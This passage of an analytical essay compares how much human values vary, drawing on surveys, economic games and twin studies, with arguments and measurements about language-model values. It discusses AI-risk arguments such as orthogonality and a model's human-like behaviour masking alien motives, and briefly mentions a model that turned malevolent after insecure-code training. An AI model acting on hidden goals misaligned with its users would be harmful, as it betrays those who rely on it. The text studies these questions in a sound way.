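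The researchers found so few differences partly because people from the same country hardly agreed with each other. Very few behaviours came up in at least half of the answers from any country, and in India none did. The Indian result is hard to interpret, because the students answered in English and the researchers had trouble understanding many of the replies. The researchers left India out of the second experiment.

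In that experiment, 427 Brazilian and 250 British students saw short descriptions of behaviour, mostly taken from the first experiment, and picked the value each one promoted. The Brazilians matched 94 of 138 descriptions to the intended value, and the British matched 110 of 137. Students in each country usually recognised the other country's examples even if they would not have thought of them.

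There were a few striking exceptions. Most of the Brazilians considered travelling a matter of pleasure, and most of the British a matter of freedom. Given the phrase "living your own life and not following the crowd", 84% of the Brazilians chose self-discipline and 83% of the British chose freedom, values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

These results only partly support the idea that nations rank values alike but attach different behaviour to them. Most of the variation in behaviour was again among individuals. The samples were also small, with about 35 people per value and country in the first experiment, and students in three cities don't represent three nations well. But the study shows why a high rating for "protecting the environment" predicts little about what a person will do, since one person may be thinking of recycling and another of giving up flying.

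People differ even in their concepts of ordinary things. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked people how similar various animals, and various politicians, were to each other and which features they had. From the answers, they estimated that at least ten to thirty versions of each common concept exist in the population. Participants also greatly overestimated how many others shared their own version. If people's concepts of animals vary this much, concepts like fairness and harm probably do too, although the study did not test them. Some disagreements that look like conflicts of value may be about the meaning of a word, and some people who seem to agree may find that they don't when they have to act.

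### Choices about money

Economists prefer to learn what people want from the trade-offs they make. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, measured six preferences among 80,000 people in 76 countries that hold about 90% of the world's population. They selected their questions by running experiments with real money in Germany and keeping the questions that best predicted participants' choices. The last column of the table gives the share of all variation among individuals that their country accounts for.

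| Preference | What respondents answered | Variation between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | whether they would take money now or more in 12 months, and how willing they are to wait | 13.5% |
| Altruism | how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would donate, and how willing they are to give | 12.3% |
| Positive reciprocity | how valuable a present they would give a helpful stranger, and how willing they are to return favours | 12.0% |
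| Risk taking | whether they would take a sure payment or a lottery, and how willing they are to take risks | 9.0% |
| Trust | whether they assume that other people have only the best intentions | 8.2% |
| Negative reciprocity | how willing they are to take revenge and to punish unfairness | 7.0% |

Differences between countries account for roughly a tenth of the variation in each preference, much as they do for values. So two random people from the same country differ only about 5% less than two people from different countries.

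Falk and colleagues interviewed each person once, so passing moods and careless answers count as variation within countries. If half of that variation were such noise, differences between countries would account for 18% of the remaining variation instead of 10%, leaving more than four fifths within countries. The trust measure is the weakest of the six because it depends on one question, and the revenge measure relies on what people say about themselves. The money in the other questions was imaginary.

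Even a tenth of the variation can matter for a whole society when many people act together. Countries whose people were on average more willing to punish and take revenge had armed conflicts more often, and countries with more patient people were richer. These are correlations, and conflict may make people vengeful instead of the other way round.

In anthropological experiments, people have played games for real money. The best-known is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum with a second player. Both players keep their shares if the second player accepts, and otherwise neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept any positive amount, so a selfish first player who expected this would offer almost nothing. University students around the world typically offer 40% to 50% and reject offers of 20% about half the time.

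In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) tested whether the way students play the ultimatum game reflects human nature or is particular to students. Twelve field researchers took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers, where 564 pairs played it anonymously for at least a day's wage. The average offer ranged from 26% of the stake, among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, to 58%. In Lamalera, an Indonesian village, it was more than half.

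Responses to the offers varied just as much. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were for 30% or less. The Hadza of Tanzania rejected 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often rejected offers of more than half as well as low ones.

People did not behave as the selfish model predicts in any of the 15 societies. Individuals' sex, age, education and wealth did not consistently explain how they played, and differences between societies explained more. People made more generous offers where market trade was a larger part of life and where cooperation brought larger rewards. They also tended to play the way they dealt with each other in everyday life. A low offer may therefore reflect what people in that society expect from a stranger rather than how much they care about others. Machiguenga players, for example, accepted low offers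 almost every time, so making one probably didn't violate a local norm.

This work mainly shows that students are a narrow sample for measuring human variation. A researcher who had tested only students would have concluded that people everywhere divide money in roughly the same way. The small-scale studies also have weaknesses, since some societies contributed only ten pairs of players and each pair played once. The size of the stakes seems to be less of a problem, because results barely changed in other experiments where people played for as much as three months' income.

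### Twins and the sources of difference

Surveys and games show how much individuals differ without showing why. For that, geneticists compare identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary among people. If identical twins are more alike on some trait, the usual explanation is genetic. The simplest estimate assumes that genetic effects add up and that both kinds of twins have equally similar environments:

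heritability = 2 × (*r*ᵢ − *r*ₓ)

shared environment = 2*r*ₓ − *r*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the correlation between identical twins and *r*ₓ is the correlation between fraternal twins. The second line estimates how much of the variation comes from what twins in one family share, such as their parents' teaching.

Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues (2015), in *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, collected almost every twin study published between 1958 and 2012, a total of 2,748 publications on 17,804 traits. The average reported heritability was 49%. For temperament and personality, the correlations were 0.47 for identical twins and 0.23 for fraternal twins. These correlations give a heritability of 48% and a shared-environment effect of −1%, which is zero within the method's error. Growing up in the same home seems to do almost nothing to make siblings' personalities alike.

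For social values, by contrast, the correlations were 0.49 for identical twins and 0.41 for fraternal twins, which give a heritability of only 16% and a shared environment of 33%. Families therefore appear to pass on values largely by upbringing, though there are far fewer studies of values than of personality, and the heritability estimate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The method may also attribute some genetic influence to upbringing. People often marry partners with similar values, which can make their fraternal twins genetically more alike than the formula assumes and inflate the estimate for the shared environment.

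Personality scores of identical twins who grew up together have a correlation of 0.47, which means the average gap between twins is about 73% of the average gap between two strangers. Some of the gap between twins is measurement error, but it suggests that people with the same genes and the same home are still far from psychologically identical.

Estimates of heritability also depend on the method. *Heritability of personality*, another meta-analysis, estimated it at 47% from twin studies but only 22% from studies of families and adopted children. The two estimates should be about the same if genetic effects simply add up and the environments of identical twins are no more alike than those of other siblings. Either people treat identical twins more alike, or personality depends partly on combinations of genes that only identical twins reliably share. Polderman and colleagues found that 84%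 of the twin studies on personality were compatible with simple addition, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

These percentages don't measure how large human differences are. Nearly all the samples also came from rich countries, with only 0.2% of the twin studies from Africa and 0.5% from South America. Genes might account for a smaller share of the differences in places where children's circumstances vary more than they do in Europe or North America.

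### Rare people and rare situations

Averages and standard deviations give little information about the small number of people at the extremes. Psychopathy is the most relevant extreme for the question of values, because it involves a lack of empathy and remorse, along with manipulative and often impulsive behaviour. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths. But in the studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist, which many specialists regard as the standard assessment, the figure was 1.2%.

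The two figures differ partly because psychopathy is a matter of degree and researchers draw the line in different places. Even at 1.2%, a random group of 500 adults would include about six psychopaths. Human societies already contain many people with little concern for others and mostly cope. A value survey would be a poor way to find these people, since someone who deceives others easily can rate honesty and loyalty as highly as anyone else.

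Ordinary people might also act differently in situations that researchers can't easily create, as a small change to the ultimatum game suggests. In the dictator game, the second player has to accept whatever the first player decides. Students offer 40% to 45% on average in the ultimatum game but 20% to 30% in the dictator game, where the most common offer is nothing. Some of the generosity in the ultimatum game is therefore probably fear of a refusal.

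In the dictator game, the dictator controls only a modest sum for a few minutes while an experimenter keeps the records, then returns to a life among people who can refuse, retaliate or call the police. No survey or experiment has tested what people would do with lasting power that nobody could check, because no researcher can give it to them. Everything psychologists and economists have measured about human values comes from people who depend on others' cooperation.

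## The argument from the range of possible minds

The recombination of genes limits how far human minds can differ in design, but engineers face no similar limit. Several writers on AI infer from this that an AI could differ from us, and from other AIs, far more than any two people differ. They imagine a space of all possible minds, in which distance stands for difference. All the humans who ever lived occupy one tiny region of it, and an AI could come from anywhere else. If they are right, people have reason to fear an AI's values more than a neighbour's, even before anyone has measured either.

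### From Sloman to Bostrom

The idea of a space of possible minds began as a research programme rather than a warning. The British philosopher Aaron Sloman published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* in 1984, and in the later *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* he still urged researchers to study many kinds of minds, natural and artificial, instead of only adult human ones. He wanted to know what requirements different minds meet, much as a biologist asks what niche an animal occupies. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan took up the phrase in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) and included extraterrestrial minds and minds that could have evolved but never did. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treated every mind as software and proved that there are infinitely many minds.

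Yudkowsky used this idea to warn about prediction in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), the sequel to his post on the psychological unity of humankind. He called it a trick question to ask what AIs will be like, because it assumes that AIs are a natural class, a group whose members share so much that studying some of them reveals what the others are like. Humans are such a class because they share a brain architecture. Yudkowsky compared "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck, a category whose members may have little in common.

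His diagram showed humanity as a dot. Around it he drew a region of minds smarter than us but still recognisably people, then a larger region of whatever those might grow into, and then all other possible minds. He thought two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which at least share ATP synthase, an enzyme that has hardly changed in two billion years.

A commenter, Phil Goetz, agreed that the space is very large but rejected the petunia comparison. He argued that ATP synthase is a building block, and nature can assemble the same blocks into very different things. By the same reasoning, two novels from different countries might have less in common than *Hamlet* has with a restaurant menu, because *Hamlet* and the menu both contain the word "the". The objection also applies to other comparisons. The distance between two minds depends on which features one counts, as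 with the personality scales that put men and women either close together or far apart, and nobody has agreed on the features for minds in general.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applied the argument to goals rather than designs. The personalities of Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher, and Benny Hill, a television comedian, seem vastly different to us. Bostrom thinks this is because we judge the difference against the range of people we know, which on his view is small compared with the range of possible minds. If Arendt's and Hill's brains lay side by side, an observer might not be able to tell which was whose.

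Bostrom also thought an AI could be less human-like in its motives than an alien. The alien would presumably have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury or offspring, and if it came from a social species it might resent free-riders. An AI need not care about any of this. Its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

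### What the size of the space can show

Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that if designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible minds. Any one of them could be a counterexample to the claim that every possible mind has some property, or could show that at least one does.

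This is a good argument against the claim that a sufficiently intelligent being must be kind, because one counterexample refutes that claim. The argument works equally well against the claim that every AI must be hostile. Yudkowsky accepted this in 2008 and advised readers to resist both generalisations. Bostrom similarly limited the orthogonality thesis, in a footnote, to what is logically possible. A forecast about the AIs that people will actually build also requires an estimate of which possible minds their methods can produce.

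Even the distance between two AIs does not follow from the size of the space of possible minds. Suppose that a mind is a list of a billion yes-or-no choices, and that the distance between two minds is the number of choices on which they differ. Two minds drawn at random would differ on about 500 million choices. Now suppose that the available methods, hardware and data settle 99.9% of the choices in advance. The remaining million choices still allow 2^1,000,000 minds that could be built, a number with more than 300,000 digits. But two of these drawn at random would differ on only about 500,000 choices, a thousandth of the earlier distance.

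The example treats all choices as equally important, and they may not be. A single choice among a billion might determine whether a mind cares about suffering. Bostrom similarly acknowledges that differences between brains that look small can have profound effects. So the calculation shows that the number of possible minds is no evidence that buildable minds have different values, but it doesn't show that their values are similar.

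The blogger segyges, in *Counting arguments and AI*, makes a related objection to reasoning from the size of a set of options. Autocorrect on a phone works only because it doesn't have to check every text that a user might want to type. Similarly, training starts from a particular network and changes it in small steps, each of which depends on the data, rather than picking a mind at random from all the minds that could pass the training.

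### Which minds people can build

Nearly all of today's leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the network in the direction that reduces the error. They are also trained on much of the same text, a large part of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Yudkowsky's comparison with "everything that isn't a duck" therefore seems wrong for these systems. They have common causes, as members of a species do, so a researcher who studies one can reasonably expect to learn something about another.

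This undermines the claim that AIs will differ widely from each other more than the claim that they will differ from humans. Systems produced by similar processes could all be far from humans, as most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested were. To argue that AIs will also be close to humans, one needs a reason to think that those processes produce humanlike minds.

One such reason comes from a theory of how people acquire their values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, outlines the work of Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. They think a value is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, and they call such an influence a shard. When a friend smiles, for example, the brain's reward system responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding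 to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such episodes, the person has a lasting tendency to seek out and please friends.

If this is how people acquire values, genes supply a learning process and a set of rewards rather than the values themselves, which people learn from experience. Modern AI training is broadly similar, with a lot of prediction followed by a smaller amount of reinforcement. Human childhood is therefore evidence about what AI systems learn, and arguably the best evidence available, since it is the only process known to have produced human values.

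People who hold this view tend to reject the picture of humans as a dot in a sphere of possible minds. Real processes almost never produce points that fill the whole space of possibilities. An image with randomly coloured pixels would look like static, and real photographs are a vanishingly small part of all possible images. Minds may be like this, because few learning processes work well in practice, and evolution and human researchers seem to have found similar ones. On this account, what a system learns depends more on its data than on the details of its network. Since people's lives are quite varied while developers train their models on much the same text, humans could even vary more than AIs.

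Two engineering results seem to support this. Researchers have joined the first part of one network to the last part of another from a separate training run, and the combination worked. Others trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. Those numbers set how far the network moved along 40 directions, which the researchers had found by first training it in the ordinary way and examining the path it took. The second result therefore shows that training follows a narrow path from a given start, but not that all training leads to the same place.

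The analogy with childhood is also imperfect. Children everywhere have roughly the same reward system, which evolution shaped over millions of years to respond to smiles, sweetness and pain, whereas developers choose an AI's rewards and may choose badly. Yudkowsky often uses ice cream to illustrate how training can miss its target, since evolution selected for reproduction and produced creatures that want a food their ancestors never encountered. Shard theorists reply that this is not mysterious, because eating sugar and fat was rewarding and so people came to like foods rich in both. They conclude that developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour. Their explanation seems right, but their advice is hard to follow because developers often use another AI model to assign rewards.

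The disagreement is largely about whether the data or the learner matters more. Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, imagines an AI with something like a human childhood, including a loving mother and playmates, and argues that for a sufficiently capable system this would matter more than being made of transistors. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* tests the same intuition by imagining that aliens trained a transformer on their own internet. The result might resemble the aliens or our own language models. If Viteri is right, it should resemble the aliens, and by the same reasoning our models should resemble us.

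No one can run that experiment, but the two answers imply different things about future models. If data matters most, models should become less human-like as human text makes up less of their training. Developers already train models to solve computer-generated mathematics problems and to produce answers that another model rates highly.

Language models also complicate Bostrom's claim that it would be easier to give an AI a simple goal than human-like values. The claim holds for a chess program, whose only goal is to win. But nobody knows how to train a language model to care only about the digits of pi, while training one to talk about fairness and regret in a recognisably human way was almost a by-product of predicting text. Bostrom allowed that an AI made by copying a human brain might inherit human motives. Language models are an intermediate case that he didn't discuss there, since they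 copy what people have written rather than their brains.

### Predicting people without resembling them

Soares and Yudkowsky, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone, think that learning to copy people's writing doesn't make a system like those people. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to the book, compares a language model to an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She has to know them as individuals, just as a language model has to predict particular writers rather than an average one. No one would expect this to make her drunk, and if it did, she would get worse at the job, since she might confuse one drunk with another.

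Soares and Yudkowsky think people find this hard to accept because humans predict each other by a shortcut. To guess what Alice will do when she is angry, a person can become a little angry and notice what they feel like doing. This works because both have the same kind of brain. A language model starts with no such resemblance and must learn to predict everyone from scratch, so Soares and Yudkowsky expect it to find some other method. They conclude that its human-like behaviour is a mask over something that isn't very human-like.

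The philosopher Ned Block defended the principle behind this long before language models existed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he argued that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation and still process information differently. He imagined a machine that held a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list. The example shows that behaviour can't prove how a system works inside, but not that systems that behave alike usually work differently. A list of that size could not fit in the universe, so any real system has to use a more compact method.

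The actress argument has a similar limit. Its example, drunkenness, is convenient because it makes thinking worse. A predictor would lose much less by having, say, some concern for fairness, and knowing what fairness requires would help it predict many people. The argument gives a reason to doubt that a good predictor shares the traits of the people it predicts, but no reason to think that its own traits are especially strange. It also applies best to a base model. Post-training makes the model play one character almost all the time, and an actress might well change if she played the same part for years while someone adjusted her brain to improve the performance. Soares and Yudkowsky think that anyone who claims this needs a further argument, and nobody has yet produced a conclusive one.

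Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that this reasoning discounts the most direct evidence. They argue that millions of people use AIs every day, often with new tools and in situations that did not occur in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Soares and Yudkowsky answer that language models are noisy evidence, because developers train them on human writing and then shape them into friendly products.

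If strange motives usually showed themselves in everyday use, people would have noticed by now, so the record of everyday use is evidence against the view that models are constantly resisting their training. It is weaker evidence about situations where the stakes and opportunities are new, because a system whose values matched ours on familiar tasks but differed elsewhere would produce the same record.

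Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that image classifiers don't work quite as human vision does. Someone can alter a photograph of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. Classifiers are still reliable enough for many uses, including on kinds of images they weren't trained on. Carlsmith thinks AIs with alien motives might be similar, but he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people. Altered photographs are rare unless somebody sets out to make them, whereas a capable AI might search for unusual options itself.

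### Looking inside the networks

Researchers can partly avoid the argument about masks by comparing networks' internal workings. When a network processes an image or a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a representation. The individual numbers in two networks rarely match, so researchers usually compare patterns of similarity. If one network represents a cat and a dog similarly and a lorry very differently, researchers check whether the other network does the same.

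*Individual differences among deep neural network models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2020), an early and influential study, compared ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. All ten were about equally accurate. Their early layers were much alike, but their later layers differed substantially. The relations between whole categories, such as cats and lorries, were mostly similar across the networks. The arrangement of individual cats varied more, because the task of naming categories leaves that open.

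Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, whatever data they learned from. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. The researchers then gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and checked whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was 0.16, where 1 would be a complete match. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was mostly noise or a real difference.

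Later tests have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. They shuffled the data to find the score that chance alone would produce. After they corrected for it, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are each other's neighbours remained.

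The evidence for shared structure is stronger among text models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one text model's representations into another's without having the same text in both. This is like matching two maps without place names by the arrangement of their towns, which could not work if the arrangements were unrelated. The models had different designs and training sets, but they had all learned from human writing, so the shared structure could come from the world that writing describes or from the writing itself.

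Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in networks simple enough to inspect completely. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* compares two kinds of small network that each produce a single picture, such as a skull. The first kind came from a website where users bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second kind by gradient descent to produce the same picture. Although the outputs matched, changing one weight in a bred network might open the skull's mouth, while similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. The same behaviour can therefore come from very different workings, and in this case the difference appeared as soon as someone changed the weights.

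Comparisons with people give mixed results too. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the odd one out of three objects. They used 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects to derive 66 dimensions that explained the models' judgements. Most of the dimensions were easy to interpret, and objects formed groups much as they do in human judgements. The dimensions also corresponded to activity in areas of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places.

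Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used the same odd-one-out task in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* and found that people sorted objects mainly by meaning, while image networks relied much more on visual properties such as shape and texture. The two studies are compatible because the first tested models that had learned from language, which already contains human ways of sorting things. Both favour the view that data matters a great deal, and neither gives much support to the idea that any good learner ends up with human concepts.

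All of these studies are about how networks represent objects and texts, and having a concept of something is different from valuing it. A confidence trickster needs an accurate idea of honesty, and people with psychopathy often know very well what will hurt someone. If language models have roughly human concepts of cruelty and kindness, a developer can aim training at kindness, which would be much harder with a mind that lacked those concepts. But a model could also use the same concepts for other purposes. The helpful model that turned malevolent after training on insecure code didn't need a new understanding of good and evil.

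## Personality and value questionnaires given to language models

Asking a model is the most direct way to find out what it values, which studies of its concepts don't settle. Researchers have given language models many of the questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, usually sending one question at a time with a list of permitted answers. The models' answers fit on the same scales as people's, so the difference between them is easy to calculate. It is harder to tell whether a model picked an answer because of the question's content.

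### Models and people in one value space

Zhang and colleagues made the largest comparison, of 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered 242 questions from the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They gave the models the same questions, pairing each with 625 descriptions of circumstances that varied in economic pressure, social norms, danger to the community and rank in a hierarchy.

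To measure values, the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1. For a question about how important friends are, "very important" scored 1, "rather important" 0.66, "not very important" 0.33 and "not at all important" 0. Five language models decided by majority vote which of Schwartz's ten values each question concerned. A respondent's score for a value was their average score on the questions that concerned it, so each person and each model had a list of ten numbers. The distance between two lists was again calculated with Pythagoras's theorem.

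The table gives some models' distances from the human average. The last column compares them with 0.527, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the average distance between humans.

| Model | Type | Distance from the human average | Compared with 0.527 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | commercial | 1.505 | +186% |
| GPT-4o mini | commercial | 1.138 | +116% |
| GPT-5 | commercial | 0.974 | +85% |
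| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | commercial | 0.643 | +22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | commercial | 0.608 | +15% |
| Doubao 1.5 | commercial | 0.536 | +2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | open-weight | 0.909 | +73% |
| Hunyuan 4B | open-weight | 0.505 | −4% |
| Hunyuan 7B | open-weight | 0.410 | −22% |

Zhang and colleagues report that commercial models were on average 87% above this figure, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 43% above it. The 87% may be slightly too high, because the twelve commercial models they list individually average 80%. A distance of 0.95, typical for those twelve, would result from a gap of 0.30 on each of the ten values, which is roughly one step on a question with four answers.

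The percentages may still understate how unusual the models are. If 0.527 is the average distance between two randomly chosen people, then for bell-shaped data it is √2 times the average person's distance from the human average, which would be about 0.37. Compared with that distance, Claude Opus 4.6 is 63% further out than a typical person instead of 15%, and the average commercial model is about two and a half times as far out.

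The language models in the table also differed in their distance from the human average. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than twice as far from it as either Claude model, and Hunyuan 7B, a small model from the Chinese company Tencent, was closer than any of the commercial models.

Zhang and colleagues describe the models as crystallising around one narrow set of values. They sorted the human respondents into five types, the rarest of which makes up 10.5% of them and scores high on excitement, power and independence. Nine of the twelve commercial models were closest to this type. But six of those nine are OpenAI models, so part of the apparent agreement is among one company's products. Six of the ten open-weight models were closest to a different type, whose members score low on all ten values.

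The small spread in each model's answers is also hard to interpret, because it comes from 625 imagined situations rather than from many people. It shows that a model's answers varied less between situations than a nation's answers vary between people, but it is weak evidence of how much models would vary as a population.

The value labels are the weakest part of the study. On this scoring, the average person's three highest values were universalism, power and conformity, although Schwartz and Bardi found that power ranked last. All five language models that sorted the questions linked the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity, which are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so a respondent who cares a lot about friends scores higher on both. Excitement came first for most of the commercial models, but this is weak evidence that they value it highly. The distances are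 more trustworthy than the labels, because a model that answered every question as the average person does would be at distance zero however the questions were sorted.

### Traits and habits of answering

Even a real difference in answers may come from response bias rather than values. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) estimated how much of the difference between models comes from such bias in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave a 300-statement personality questionnaire to 56 post-trained models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Ten of the models were commercial, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. The other 46 were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion weights.

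The questionnaire measures the Big Five, the broad traits that personality psychologists use most: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress). About half of the statements for each trait are reverse items, where agreement indicates less of the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse item. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, whereas a respondent who tends to pick high numbers regardless of the statement agrees with both.

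Meyer and colleagues wrote each answer as a sum:

*x* = *m* + *k*(θ − *m*) + *b* + ε

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), θ is the respondent's trait, *b* is the response bias and ε is noise. The sign *k* is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items. Suppose a model is fairly calm, with a neuroticism of θ = 2, but has a bias of *b* = 1 towards high numbers. Without noise, it marks 3 + (2 − 3) + 1 = 3 on forward items and 3 − (2 − 3) + 1 = 5 on reverse items. A psychologist who asked only forward items would put its neuroticism at 3 and conclude it was neither calm nor anxious.

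With both forward and reverse items, the psychologist can recover both the trait and the bias. The trait is the midpoint plus half the difference between the forward and reverse answers, 3 + (3 − 5)/2 = 2. The bias is the average of the two answers minus the midpoint, (3 + 5)/2 − 3 = 1.

The same logic applies to a whole group. If its members differ mostly in the trait, those with high forward averages will have low reverse averages, and the correlation ρ between the two will be negative. If they differ mostly in bias, the correlation will be positive. Apart from noise, the correlation equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, divided by their sum, so

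share of variation due to bias = (1 + ρ)/2

The correlation was negative for every trait among people, from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism, and positive for every trait among models, from 0.61 for agreeableness to 0.81 for extraversion. Response bias therefore accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models.

Five of the models gave every statement the same rating. Excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly, to between 0.55 and 0.74. Misunderstanding words like "not" was not the cause either, because the result was nearly the same for reverse-scored items without a negation.

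The bias also doesn't seem to come from training models to please users. Such training might make models agree with everything, but some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Meyer and colleagues did not find the cause.

These percentages are ratios, so they can be high either because bias is large or because the trait hardly varies. For example, if the models' traits had a standard deviation of 0.1 and their biases one of 0.25, bias would account for 86% of the variation even though neither number is large. Meyer and colleagues found that models had more bias than people and varied less in the traits, with most models close to the midpoint on all five. The models may therefore hardly differ in personality on these scales.

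Better models are less biased, but still more biased than the average person. On an index of average bias, the average person scored 0.09, the commercial models 0.23 and the open-weight models 0.48. Size made little difference among the open-weight models. There were too few commercial models for firm statistics, but even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 gave noticeably different profiles on forward and reverse items.

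Asking the models to make choices instead of describing themselves did not remove the bias. The researchers also used 24 measures of risk-taking, some questionnaires and some lottery games. In a lottery game, a risk-lover should choose option A when A is the gamble and option B when B is, but many models favored one label regardless of what it stood for. The bias was larger on the risk measures than on the personality questionnaire.

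This also explains why researchers had thought that models have coherent personalities. Psychologists usually check how well a test's items agree with each other using a number called Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when they agree perfectly. On tests with few or no reverse items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally be excellent. On balanced tests, they fell to about zero. Across the 29 measures, the higher the proportion of reverse items, the less coherent the models seemed (a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people).

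### What response bias does to the value distances

Zhang and colleagues did not estimate response bias, so their distances may include it. In the equation of Meyer and colleagues, if a proportion *p* of a test's items are reversed, the usual scoring gives

score = θ + (1 − 2*p*)*b*

The bias cancels out when half of the questions are reversed and has its full effect when none are. Zhang and colleagues marked some questions as counting against a value, which cancels part of the bias, but their method doesn't ensure that the two kinds of question balance.

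Suppose a model has exactly the values of the average person but leans towards high answers by 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, and a fifth of the questions for each value are reversed. Each of its ten scores would then be (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.12 too high, and its distance from the human average would be √10 × 0.12 ≈ 0.38. It would appear as far from the average as a typical person is, only because of how it uses the scale. A model that leaned towards low answers by the same amount would be equally far from the average in the opposite direction, and because distances are always positive, the two biases wouldn't cancel.

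Some of the human types in the study may also partly reflect habits of answering. Nearly a quarter of respondents belong to the type that scores low on all ten values. This is an odd set of priorities under Schwartz's theory, since someone who cares little for tradition ought to care more for novelty, but people who tend to pick the lower answers would produce the same pattern. If two of the five types partly reflect such habits, a model's being closest to one of them is not good evidence about its values.

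Bias probably can't explain the whole distance, though. With a fifth of the questions reversed, bias alone would produce a distance of 0.95 only if the lean were 0.5, which means always choosing the top answer. Commercial models are also less biased than the others in Meyer and colleagues' data but further from people in Zhang and colleagues' data, and we would expect the opposite if bias were the main cause. Applying the finding to values is an extrapolation, because Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and attitudes to risk. The distance between models and the average person is likely to be real, but nobody knows how much smaller it would be without response bias.

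### Stable reactions to particular things

Kriegmair and Wulff found individuality in models' word ratings, even if bias explains almost all differences between models on a personality test. Wulff is also an author of the paper on the personality test. Ten models gave 74.9 million ratings of words on 14 scales. Idiosyncratic reactions to particular words accounted for 16.9% of the variation, and differences between words on which the models agreed accounted for 32.1%. Response bias and noise made up the rest, about half.

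Idiosyncrasy accounted for only 4.8% of the variation in how pleasant words seemed, where the models largely agreed, but 34.0% of the variation in how strongly they associated words with men or women. To check whether such figures could arise by chance, the researchers simulated data in which no model had any idiosyncrasy and analysed it in the same way. Idiosyncrasy never accounted for more than 0.033% of the variation in the simulated data.

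Kriegmair and Wulff also tested whether a model's unusual ratings fit together. Suppose one model rates "casino" as less pleasant than the other models do, after adjusting for its bias. If that rating is part of a coherent outlook, the model's unusual ratings of "casino" on other scales, such as excitement, should help predict it. The researchers predicted each model's deviations on one scale from its own deviations on the other thirteen, and then from other models' deviations. A model's own deviations predicted between 1.7 and 3.4 times as well, so each model seemed to have its own pattern of deviations across scales.

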